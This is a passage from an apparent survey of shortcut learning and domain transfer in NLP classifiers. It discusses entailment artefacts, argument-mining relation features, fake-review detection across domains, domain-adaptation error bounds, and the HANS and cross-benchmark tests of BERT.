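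A high hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular classifier uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided SNLI's test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three of the best neural networks of the time, all trained on both sentences. The networks scored 84.7–86.5% overall, 92.4–93.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4–72.7% on the hard ones.

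Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks relied heavily on artefacts. That is probably right, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or doubtful labels. The networks still classified about 70% of the hard pairs correctly, roughly twice what guessing would achieve. Clues in the hypothesis had led fastText to the wrong answer on these pairs, so the networks must have learned something from the premises too.

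Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If "no" marks contradictions, removing all the contradictions that contain it leaves the word only in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead.

### Support and attack in student essays

Argument datasets mostly consist of text that people wrote for other reasons, so they should not have artefacts of this kind, but they do have regularities that come from the genre. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, built a system that finds the claims and premises in student essays, links them, and labels each link as support or attack. They trained and tested it on 402 essays.

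An SVM assigns the labels in the last step. Its features are the single words of the supporting or attacking statement and of the text just before it, sentiment scores, parts of speech, grammatical patterns, the statement's length and position, the output of a program that recognises discourse relations, and word vectors. It gets no features of the statement being supported or attacked, so it is a partial-input classifier by design.

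| | F1, support | F1, attack | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "support" | 95.7 | 0 | 47.8 |
| "Attack" for everything in the second-last paragraph | 77.6 | 20.1 | 56.2 |
| SVM | 94.7 | 41.3 | 68.0 |
| Human annotators | 97.5 | 70.3 | 84.4 |

These F1 scores, and those below, are out of 100. The SVM's 94.7 for support is a point lower than the score for always answering "support". Unlike that baseline, the SVM recognises some of the attacks, which make up only 92 of the 1,113 test examples. Even the crude rule about the second-last paragraph finds a few, because writing guides tell students to put opposing arguments there.

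The step that links statements does use features of both statements, but it also depends on the layout of an essay. Students often begin a paragraph with its claim, so Stab and Gurevych tried a rule that links every other statement in a paragraph to the first one. The rule had a macro F1 of 70.0, compared with 71.7 for the SVM. In their experiments on the training essays, removing the position and length features lowered the SVM's score most, from 73.3 to 71.5. Removing the words raised it slightly, to 73.6, although none of these differences was statistically significant. A court judgment or a medical report has a different layout, so these cues would help little there.

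Opitz and Frank (2019), in *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis*, rebuilt the labelling SVM to find out where its evidence came from. Their version performed slightly better than the original, with a macro F1 of 69.3. The essays suited this purpose because the annotators had marked clauses instead of whole sentences. In "Therefore, people should not smoke", the marked statement is "people should not smoke", and "therefore" lies outside it.

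This let Opitz and Frank separate content features, which come from the marked statements, from context features, which come from the surrounding text and include the statement's position in its paragraph. For each of three versions of the task, they trained one SVM on each group of features and a third on both groups.

| Task | Content only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or attack, from one statement | 57.3 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
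| Support or attack, from two linked statements | 56.3 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Support, attack or neither, from any two statements | 43.4 | 59.3 | 56.1 |

An SVM with no access to the statements did better in every task than one that used only the statements. In the two tasks with pairs of statements, it also did better than the SVM with all the features. Opitz and Frank couldn't explain exactly why adding the statements made the results worse, but they suggest that an SVM with fewer features is less likely to overfit.

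In the three-way task, always answering "neither" would score 24.8, calculated from the class counts, so the content features did help. But they were almost useless for attacks, with an F1 of 9.9 compared with 34.8 for the context. (The average of the three class scores is 43.1 for content, 58.1 for context and 50.7 for both, so the published macro F1 apparently uses the second formula that Opitz and Burst describe. The order is the same either way.)

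Opitz and Frank then changed the test essays without retraining the SVMs. In one test they replaced each statement's context with that of another statement chosen at random, and in a second they deleted the context. The content-only SVM, which doesn't use context, now did better than the other two in all three tasks. For the labels "support" and "neither", it sometimes led by more than 50 points.

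With the context deleted, the context-only SVM had no features left and was bound to fail. The SVM trained on all the features still had every word of both statements, but it did worse than the SVM trained on those words alone. During training it had come to depend on the context and had learned too little from the statements.

Opitz and Frank admit that shuffling contexts is artificial. But their test resembles a realistic use, in which a program collects statements about one controversy from thousands of documents and identifies which ones support or attack each other.

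### Why discourse markers are not the relation

"However" and "therefore" are useful cues in most kinds of text, unlike a position in the second-last paragraph. A classifier that relied on them could transfer well from essays to court judgments without having learned the support relation.

An example from Opitz and Frank shows why this conclusion would be wrong. One statement is that legalising marijuana can increase its use by teenagers. A second statement, that legalisation lets the government set age limits for buyers, attacks the first. An essay containing both might introduce the second with "however". In another article, the second statement might follow a different argument for legalisation and begin with "moreover". It still attacks the first statement, but a classifier that relies on the marker would change its answer from attack to support.

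A marker such as "therefore" shows how the writer connects a statement to something else in the same text. If the other half of the pair comes from a different document, the marker is unrelated to it. Even within one document, a writer can put "therefore" in front of a conclusion that doesn't follow. The word would contribute as much to an n-gram classifier's score for "She has a broken wrist; therefore, she has flu" as it would for a sound argument.

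So a classifier that depends on markers fails both tests from the previous section. Its prediction changes when "however" is replaced with "moreover", although the label for the two statements should stay the same. Its prediction does not change when the statement after "therefore" is replaced with an irrelevant one, although the label should. Poor transfer is good evidence that a classifier has missed the relation between statements, but good transfer is weaker evidence that it has found it.

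Within a single document, markers such as "therefore" are still often the best evidence available, and readers use them too. But a reader can also notice when the statements don't fit the marker, while a classifier gives "therefore" the same weight whether or not they fit.

### Which features identify claims

Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017) compared types of features across domains in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, using the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence contains a claim. This task is a fairer test of word features because it involves a single sentence rather than a relation between texts. The six datasets were student essays, very short argumentative texts called microtexts, online comments, Wikipedia talk pages, other web discourse, and a mixture of genres such as editorials and judicial summaries.

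They used logistic regression, which is linear like the SVM. They trained on equal numbers of claims and other sentences because claims are a minority in every dataset. They repeated this 20 times with different samples and combined the 20 classifiers' predictions by vote. The table gives macro F1, averaged over all six datasets for the in-domain tests and over every pairing of different datasets for the cross-domain tests.

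| Features | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 65.2 | 55.9 |
| Summed word vectors | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Syntax | 60.7 | 54.3 |
| Position, length and punctuation | 54.5 | 51.1 |
| Output of a discourse parser | 54.4 | 32.7 |
| All of these | 65.1 | 56.2 |
| Random answers | 50.4 | 49.9 |

Single words were the best feature group both within and across domains, but their lead over random answers shrank from 14.8 points within a domain to 6.0 across domains. Syntax lost less and was only 1.6 points behind single words across domains, presumably because grammatical patterns recur more reliably than vocabulary.

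The discourse features come from a program that labels relations such as contrast and cause, including relations that no marker expresses. Within a domain, they worked well on the microtexts, scoring 70.0, but were close to random on four of the other five datasets. In new domains, they were on average much worse than random. Contrasts and causes occur in every kind of text, but the sentences that contain them are apparently claims in some datasets and not in others, just as "because" signals different labels in SNLI and in arguments.

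Few words transferred between datasets. Daxenberger and colleagues compared the errors of neural networks trained on different datasets and found that "should" was especially helpful, followed by words such as "would" and "article". On the microtexts, labeling every sentence that contains "should" as a claim gave a macro F1 of 76.1, better than logistic regression with all features (74.4) and not far below the best system (79.8). This rule was much less successful on the other datasets, though "should" still had some value there.

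The rule works because about half of the claims in the microtexts recommend a policy, such as that every country should abandon the death penalty. "Should" therefore signals a recommendation, which is one type of claim. The rule misses other types, such as "Therefore, 10% of the students in my logic class are left-handed", a claim in the mixed-genre dataset.

Differences in labelling account for some of the low scores. One member of the team read 50 claims from each dataset and found that those from the online comments included a single insult and a recipe for a casserole. No feature could identify claims equally well in that dataset and in the student essays, because their annotators were looking for different things.

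### A linear SVM on unfamiliar argument datasets

*A Dataset Independent Set of Baselines for Relation Prediction in Argument Mining* (Cocarascu, Cabrio and colleagues, 2020) tested a linear SVM on predicting whether one text supports or attacks another, in datasets it had not trained on. Its features were tf-idf word weights, the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives the two texts share, measures of sentiment and grammar, and the output of a separate program that predicts entailment. The SVM therefore had more information than a pure n-gram classifier.

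Cocarascu and colleagues trained the classifier on four of ten datasets, one at a time, and tested it each time on the other nine. One of the four came from AIFdb, a large database of argument maps that mark inferences and conflicts between statements. For this experiment, they counted inferences as support and conflicts as attack. They had no separate label for rephrasing, where one statement restates another.

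The last column of the table shows the expected score from choosing between support and attack by coin toss, calculated from the number of examples in each test dataset.

| Training data | F1, attack | F1, support | Macro F1 | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 36.8 | 63.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Debate motions (IBM) | 45.6 | 48.9 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Web arguments | 45.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
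| AIFdb | 57.1 | 29.1 | 43.1 | 49.1 |

On average, the SVM did at best about as well as random guessing. The version trained on AIFdb, where most examples are attacks, did clearly worse. On arguments from the 1960 Nixon–Kennedy presidential campaign, it scored 68 for attack and 0 for support, exactly what it would get by labeling everything an attack. Another SVM, trained and tested on arguments from that campaign, had scored 77 for attack and 75 for support. The two SVMs used different features, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole difference.

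More complex models hardly helped. The best neural network that Cocarascu and colleagues tried scored 54.5 after training on two datasets instead of one. The best version with BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 53.7.

As with claims, the datasets may account for some of the failure. Some datasets pair single sentences, others pair whole paragraphs, and in one the second "statement" is just a topic with "is good" added. Even a classifier that had fully learned to identify support in student essays might label some of these pairs differently. But it should do better than chance on pairs such as the AIFdb example in which "the water temperature is perfect" supports the claim that Burleigh Heads Beach is the best.

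## How far accuracy falls in a new domain, and what predicts the fall

Argument datasets differ in what their annotators count as support, so a poor score on an unfamiliar one is hard to explain. Tasks that label a single text, such as classifying the hotel reviews, are simpler. In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier on those reviews and tested it on reviews from another city and of other kinds of business.

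### Fake reviews of hotels, restaurants and doctors

Ott and colleagues trained an SVM with single words as its only features, and it was 88.4% accurate on reviews of Chicago hotels. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of SVM on the Chicago reviews, and it was 79.9% accurate on reviews of New York hotels, 78.5% on restaurants and 55.0% on doctors, where guessing would be right half the time.

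Accuracy fell hardly more with the move to restaurants than with the move to New York. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many properties hotels and restaurants share. The restaurants were also in Chicago, so local words, including "Chicago" itself, may have helped again.

On doctor reviews, most of the SVM's errors were genuine reviews labeled fake. The test set had 200 fake and 200 genuine reviews, and the published precision (53.7%) and recall (72.5%) imply that the SVM labeled about 270 of them fake, 145 correctly and 125 wrongly. An SVM that used parts of speech instead of words labeled about 374 of the 400 fake. Li and colleagues suggest that doctor reviews may contain more of the features that indicate a fake hotel review. Possessive pronouns were one such feature, and a patient may well write "my doctor" and "my knee" in an honest review.

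Many of the part-of-speech cues carried over from hotel reviews to doctor reviews. Seven of the ten that most strongly indicated a fake hotel review, including personal pronouns and superlative adjectives, were also in the top ten for fake doctor reviews. Numbers and brackets indicated genuine reviews in both domains. A few cues reversed. Adverbs, for example, indicated a fake hotel review but a genuine doctor review.

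The part-of-speech SVM therefore seems to have failed largely because its threshold suited hotel reviews. Li and colleagues also tried a statistical model, SAGE, which allows for how common each feature is in each domain. With parts of speech, SAGE was 63.4% accurate on doctor reviews, compared with 54.0% for the SVM. With single words it was only 52.0% accurate, so allowing for the domain did not make vocabulary transfer well.

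### How the researchers obtained the fakes

Ott and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar for each fake review. They gave each worker a hotel's name and website and up to 30 minutes. They asked the worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a positive review that sounded like a customer's. The genuine reviews were five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. Ott and colleagues excluded first-time reviewers, whose reviews were more likely to be fake, and matched the lengths of the genuine reviews to those of the fakes.

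The two groups of writers therefore differed in more than honesty. One had presumably stayed at the hotel and had posted reviews before, while the other was writing for money, probably without having been there. An SVM could separate them by signs of experience without detecting lying. "Luxury" and "spa" might even have been signs of a fake because the paid writers had only a website to work from.

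Li and colleagues tested this by asking fourteen hotel employees to write false praise of their own hotels and false complaints about a competitor. A classifier using single words could tell the employees' fake reviews from the crowd workers' with 76.2% accuracy. The employees' praise also contained plenty of spatial detail, so a lack of such detail may help identify fake reviews by people who have never visited the hotel, but not those by its employees. Exaggerated sentiment and frequent use of "I" looked like more general signs of a fake.

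Crowd workers wrote all the fake reviews in the restaurant and doctor tests. The SVM's 78.5% accuracy on restaurants shows that crowd workers' fake hotel and restaurant reviews have something in common, but the tests didn't measure whether the SVM would catch fake reviews written by a restaurant's owner.

### Measuring the loss

The drop from 88.4% to 55.0% overstates the effect of changing domain, because doctor reviews are harder to classify even after training on them. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, use a measure called transfer loss, which allows for this:

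t(S, T) = e(S, T) − e(T, T)

Here e(S, T) is the error rate after training on domain S and testing on domain T, and e(T, T) is the error rate of a linear SVM trained and tested on T.

Li and colleagues reported 74.5% accuracy for a classifier trained on doctor reviews, so transfer loss accounted for about 19.5 points of the 33.4-point total drop. For restaurants, it accounted for about 3.2 of 9.9 points. These estimates are approximate because the in-domain results came from SAGE instead of an SVM.

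*Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, by Vogler and Pearl, compares smaller and larger changes of domain. It uses hotel reviews, essays on three subjects and answers to job interview questions, each with true and false examples. The table shows results for their n-gram SVM. Accuracy is the average of the recall for true and false texts, which equals ordinary accuracy here because the two were equally common. Word distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the training and test texts, and is higher when they are less alike.

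| Training texts | Test texts | Word distance | Accuracy in-domain (%) | Accuracy after the change (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive hotel reviews | Negative hotel reviews | 29.9 | 87 | 74.5 | 12.5 |
| Negative hotel reviews | Positive hotel reviews | 29.9 | 87 | 79 | 8 |
| Essays on abortion and best friends | Essays on the death penalty | 29.6 | 71 | 61.5 | 9.5 |
| Essays on abortion and the death penalty | Essays on best friends | 34.1 | 71 | 58.5 | 12.5 |
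| Essays on best friends and the death penalty | Essays on abortion | 36.2 | 71 | 68 | 3 |
| Hotel reviews and interviews | All essays | 37.0 | 71 | 51.5 | 19.5 |
| Essays and interviews | All hotel reviews | 37.9 | 87 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Hotel reviews and essays | Interviews | 38.7 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 3 |

Accuracy was close to guessing at the three largest word distances, so distance gave some warning of failure, but it predicted the size of the loss less well. The interviews were furthest from their training texts but lost only 3 points, because the SVM had barely beaten guessing even when trained on interviews. The abortion essays were further from the other essays than the death penalty essays were, yet they lost less. This may be because abortion essays are easier, since the in-domain figure of 71% is for all three subjects together.

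When domains differ in difficulty, Glorot and colleagues prefer to divide the out-of-domain error rate by the in-domain rate instead of subtracting one from the other. By that measure, the error on hotel reviews was 3.7 times as high after training on essays and interviews as after training on hotel reviews. For interviews the ratio was only 1.07.

In the three largest changes of domain, the n-gram SVM called most texts true and found only 19–37% of the false ones. Vogler and Pearl also tried features meant to capture specific detail, such as counts of numbers and prepositional phrases. Used alone, these raised the share of false texts found to 81–82% in two of the three cases, which Vogler and Pearl consider useful if missing a lie has serious consequences. But the share of true texts correctly identified fell to 22–27%. Average recall was only 51.5% and 54.5% in those two cases, so most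 of the apparent gain came from calling more texts false.

### Product reviews

The standard data for measuring transfer between domains are the Amazon reviews that Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira used to study sentiment in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (2007). The benchmark has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for each of four product types: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Training a classifier on one type and testing it on another gives twelve possible pairings.

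Classifiers transferred well between electronics and kitchen appliances, and less well between books and electronics. This is unsurprising, because people describe different kinds of products with different words. Glorot and colleagues point out that people might call a kitchen appliance "sturdy" and a DVD "hilarious".

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira also identified a measure of similarity between domains that correlated well with how easily a classifier could adapt from one to the other. They suggested using it to choose a few product types to label, so that classifiers trained on them would work on many others.

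### A bound on the error in a new domain

The theory behind such measures is a limit on a classifier's error in a new domain, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved. Call the training domain S, the new domain T and the classifier h. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate in the new domain. The terms on the right are:

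- ε_S(h), the classifier's error rate in the training domain.
- ½d, half the distance between the domains. Take two classifiers of the same type as h, such as two linear classifiers, and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. The distance d is twice the largest difference that any such pair produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
- The square-root term, which allows for error in estimating d from m unlabelled texts per domain. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of classifier is.
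- λ, the lowest total error, adding the error rates in both domains, that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

To see why the bound holds, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the new domain than in the training domain, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound, apart from the square-root term.

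That term is very large for n-gram classifiers. A linear classifier with 5,000 features has a VC dimension of 5,001. With 5,000 texts from each domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 17, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 325 million texts from each domain. The bound therefore can't predict an n-gram classifier's accuracy, but it includes some of the quantities that affect accuracy.

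### Estimating the distance between domains

A classifier can estimate the distance if it learns to tell the domains apart. It needs no sentiment or deception labels, only texts marked with the domain they came from. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used this formula:

distance = 2(1 − 2 × error rate)

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 hotel reviews and 1,000 doctor reviews by domain and makes 100 mistakes. Its error rate is 0.05, so the distance is 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8. The distance would be 2 if the classifier made no mistakes and 0 if it could only guess, since its error rate would then be 0.5.

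The 2006 paper gives a very similar figure for real text. With the original word features, it estimates the distance between financial news and biomedical abstracts at 1.796, which corresponds to an error rate of 5.1% in telling the two apart. Half of 1.796 is about 0.9, so the bound would allow almost any error in the new domain. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the financial news actually mislabelled 25.3% of the biomedical words.

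The estimate can also be too low, because training may not find the best classifier for telling the domains apart. The 2006 paper acknowledges that its estimate therefore doesn't give a valid upper bound on the error. In addition, the distance in the 2010 bound depends on disagreements between two classifiers, which can reveal differences that a single linear classifier misses.

The experiment with newspaper columnists who swapped topics shows how the estimated distance can be too low. In a simplified version, Ann writes about sport and Bob about politics in the training articles, and they swap for the test. One classifier identifies the author by topic and another by style. They agree on every training article and disagree on every test article, so the true distance is 2. But a linear classifier that has to separate the training articles from the test articles faces the chessboard pattern,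 and can get at most three of the four combinations of author and topic right, which gives an estimate of 1. Ordinary SVM training would do no better than guessing, which gives 0. The topic classifier would be wrong about every test article, even though the domains had looked fairly similar or even identical based on unlabelled text.

### What the bound can't tell

No one can calculate λ without labels from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, meaning that some classifier works well in both domains. This is reasonable for sentiment but not for every task. For example, the word "because" suggests the label "neutral" in SNLI and "support" in argument data, and unlabelled text wouldn't reveal that conflict.

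A large distance between domains also doesn't mean that accuracy will fall, because a difference affects a classifier only if it changes the features the classifier relies on. The words "hotel" and "doctor" can distinguish hotel reviews from doctor reviews almost perfectly, even if the words that indicate a fake review are the same in both. Glorot and colleagues found that features learned by a neural network transferred better than the other methods they tested in 11 of the 12 Amazon pairings, even though these features increased the estimated distance between the product types.

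Nor does a small distance guarantee good transfer. The 2006 paper reduced the word features to 200 random combinations, which cut the estimated distance from 1.796 to 0.223. The tagger's error in the new domain rose from 25.3% to 56.1%, because these combinations had also lost much of the information needed for tagging. (The paper's text says that the error fell, but its table shows the opposite.)

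Most importantly for n-gram classifiers, the bound is the same for all classifiers of the same type that have the same error rate in the training domain. Suppose two linear SVMs both have a 5% error rate on medical pairs, but one relies on "therefore" and the other on the names of diseases. They get the same bound for legal text, because the distance and λ are the same for both. Finding out which one transfers better would require examining their weights or testing them on legal pairs.

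### Three causes of a fall

A classifier's score can fall in a new domain because the vocabulary differs, the classes occur in different proportions, or a label or cue means something different there. These causes can occur together, but each has its own test.

The effect of class proportions is the easiest to check. In the full Amazon collection, only 8.3% of the music reviews used for training are negative, compared with 37.8% of the software reviews. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones in both categories would be 87.5% accurate on music and 78.7% accurate on software. The drop would come entirely from the class proportions. Researchers can test for this effect by comparing recall for each class, or by resampling the new test set to match the original class proportions. The smaller Amazon benchmark avoids the problem because half its reviews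 are negative.

To test whether labels have changed meaning, annotators can relabel a sample from the new domain using the original instructions. If their labels often differ from the existing ones, some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct by the standard it learned. A researcher can also train one classifier on labelled texts from both domains. If it does well on new texts from each, λ must be small and the two sets of labels are compatible. If it does badly, the labels may conflict, or this type of classifier may be unable to learn the task.

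A cue can indicate a different label in a new domain, even if the set of labels stays the same. In Li and colleagues' data, words about the past were among the strongest signs of a genuine hotel review but also of a fake doctor review. Comparing how often a word occurs with each label in the two domains would reveal such reversals.

Missing vocabulary needs a different test, in which researchers take the test texts from the training domain, delete every n-gram that never occurs in the new domain, and score the texts again without retraining the classifier. Any drop in accuracy shows how much the classifier depended on words that the new domain lacks. If accuracy hardly changes, the missing words aren't the main problem, though words shared by both domains may still mislead the classifier or occur at different rates.

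Changes in how often familiar words occur can make the classifier's threshold wrong, as seems to have happened with the parts of speech in doctor reviews. To check whether the threshold is at fault, a researcher can take random pairs of one fake and one genuine review and count how often the fake gets the higher score. If it usually does, the features still carry useful information and a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but changing the threshold won't help if the fake scores higher only about half the time.

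Class proportions can't explain the SVM's failure on doctor reviews, because half the reviews were fake in both the training and test data. A change in what counted as fake is also an unlikely explanation, since crowd workers wrote the fakes in both domains. The remaining explanations are words absent from the training data, shared words that occur at different rates in the two domains, and cues that indicate the opposite class in the new domain. The published accuracy, precision and recall aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

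## Whether pretrained language models avoid the problem

An n-gram SVM learns only from labelled examples, whereas a pretrained language model first learns from a large amount of general text. BERT, the best known early model of this kind, learned by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Researchers then fine-tune such a model by adding a small classifier and continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples of their task.

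### What pretraining changes

Words missing from the labelled data still get informative vectors, as they did in the experiments by Levy and colleagues. Those experiments used one vector for all of a word's uses, whereas BERT computes a new one for each occurrence, based on the surrounding words. It can therefore represent "monitor" differently as a verb in a newspaper and as a noun in a computer manual.

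Pretrained models also let the two texts interact. BERT takes both statements as one sequence and repeatedly updates each word's vector with information from the other words, a process called attention. The amount that word j contributes to the new vector of word i depends on the score

(Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ) = hᵢᵀWhⱼ, where W = QᵀK

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the current vectors of the two words, and Q and K are matrices of learned weights. This score has the same form as the word-pair score xᵀWy, but an SVM learns its W only from labelled pairs, while BERT's W comes mostly from pretraining. "Perjury" and "conviction" can affect each other's vectors even if neither word occurs in a labelled pair. By the last layer, the vector that goes into the classifier depends on both statements together, so the proof that an additive classifier must accept either (cat, furniture) or (chair, animal) doesn't apply.

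### Why fine-tuning can still select a shortcut

That last vector can contain information about the topic, the connectives, the words the statements share and perhaps the relation between them. Fine-tuning strengthens whichever features reduce the error on the labelled examples. If disease names predict support in medical pairs as well as the relation does, fine-tuning can reduce the error just as much by using the names. Shortcut learning therefore remains possible, because pretraining makes better features available but the labelled data still determine which ones the classifier uses.

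Good word vectors can even extend a shortcut to related words. An n-gram SVM that associates "cancer" with support has to learn "leukaemia" separately, but a fine-tuned model may apply the association to "leukaemia" without further training because the two words have similar vectors. It would then do better on new medical text without having learned anything about support that would help it classify courtroom text.

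### Word overlap and entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a set of shortcuts unrelated to topic. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI, the multi-genre set of entailment pairs, had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. The table gives this rule and two narrower versions, with the number of MultiNLI training pairs that fit or contradict each. The pairs in each row include those in the rows below.

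| Rule: a premise entails | Example where the rule fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

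The first rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the 392,702 training pairs. About half the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle those by adding a rule about negation and keeping the first rule.

To find out what the models had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Half the templates produce true entailments, and half produce pairs for which one of the rules gives the wrong answer. The vocabulary is simple, and every verb appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the constructions the test uses, so unfamiliar words can't explain a poor score.

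BERT was 84.1% accurate on MultiNLI. On HANS, BERT and three networks without its pretraining correctly labeled nearly all the true entailments. On the other half, where the first sentence doesn't entail the second, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on some of these sentence types, scoring 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers were 76% accurate on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy on both halves.

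Unlike single-word counts, BERT's vectors can represent who did what to whom, and earlier tests had shown that BERT handles grammar that depends on identifying the subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore mainly blame the training data, which rarely required BERT to use this information to judge entailment.

A second experiment supports this conclusion. BERT did very well on HANS, and lost no accuracy on MultiNLI, after training on data that included 30,000 added HANS-like pairs. But when the added pairs left out some sentence types, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. It scored 0% on true entailments with passive premises, probably because all the added pairs with passives were examples of non-entailment.

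### From one entailment dataset to another

HANS consists of artificial sentences designed to expose a weakness, whereas *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) used existing datasets. Six models were trained on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and tested on the other datasets and on SICK. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models. The BiLSTM reads each sentence separately and has pretrained word vectors but no pretrained language model. ESIM + ELMo adds vectors from an earlier pretrained language model to a network that compares the two sentences.

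| Training data | Test data | BiLSTM | ESIM + ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| Both | SICK | 54.5 | 57.1 | 59.1 |

BERT transferred much better than the other models between SNLI and MultiNLI. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored 10.0 points lower on SNLI and 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The BiLSTM scored 22.3 and 17.4 points lower. Some of BERT's success may come from clues that the two datasets share, since a baseline that sees only part of the input does well on each.

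On SICK, pretraining made almost no difference. After training on SNLI, BERT was 56.9% accurate, which is what a program would score by always answering "neutral". Even with 942,854 training pairs from both datasets, it reached only 59.1%. The linear classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on just 4,500 SICK pairs scored 69.6% using only sentence length and overlap. (It had a smaller test set from the same dataset.)

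Unfamiliar vocabulary probably doesn't explain why models trained on SNLI do worse on SICK, because both datasets mainly describe everyday scenes in photographs. They differ more in how they define their labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. A model could therefore label a sentence pair correctly by SNLI's definitions and still be marked wrong on SICK.

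These experiments show that a model can have the information it needs and do well on a standard benchmark, but still not use that information when the data change. Because they date from 2018 and 2019, they don't show how well a current language model would do on the same tests.

### Seventeen argument datasets

Feger and colleagues ran the largest such test on argument data. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept the 17 that labelled English sentences as argument or non-argument, were largely reproducible and had enough examples. The texts included student essays, presidential debates, medical abstracts, earnings calls and tweets. They sampled 850 sentences per label from each of the 17, so random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

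Feger and colleagues fine-tuned four models. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are general-purpose models of similar design. The fourth, WRAP, had additional pretraining for argument mining, which moved the vectors of sentences expressing similar kinds of inference or information closer together and those of dissimilar sentences further apart. They trained each model on each of the 17 datasets separately and tested it on all 17, which gave 289 combinations per model. They ran the whole experiment three times, with different samples and starting weights.

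When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the mean macro F1 was 0.79. That figure apparently uses the best of the four models for each dataset. Of the transfer results, 97% were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5. The exceptions included a BERT model trained on scientific abstracts about sustainable development, which scored 0.82 on medical abstracts. Some pairs from different genres also did well, such as online debates about vaccination and Wikipedia articles (0.79).

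The models' scores changed little when Feger and colleagues deleted the function words, discourse markers and punctuation that usually connect an argument, about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". In a separate experiment, they trained each model on 16 datasets together and tested it on the seventeenth. The table gives mean macro F1 for both experiments, with and without the deletions. The means for models trained on a single dataset seem to include the 17 cases where a model was tested on the dataset it was trained on, so the transfer scores alone would be slightly lower.

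| Model | Trained on one dataset | The same, words deleted | Trained on 16 datasets | The same, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The three general-purpose models lost at most 0.02 after training on one dataset, while WRAP lost 0.05, which was its entire lead. Feger and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose models had relied mostly on content words, and that WRAP's extra pretraining had taught it to use some of the structure of arguments.

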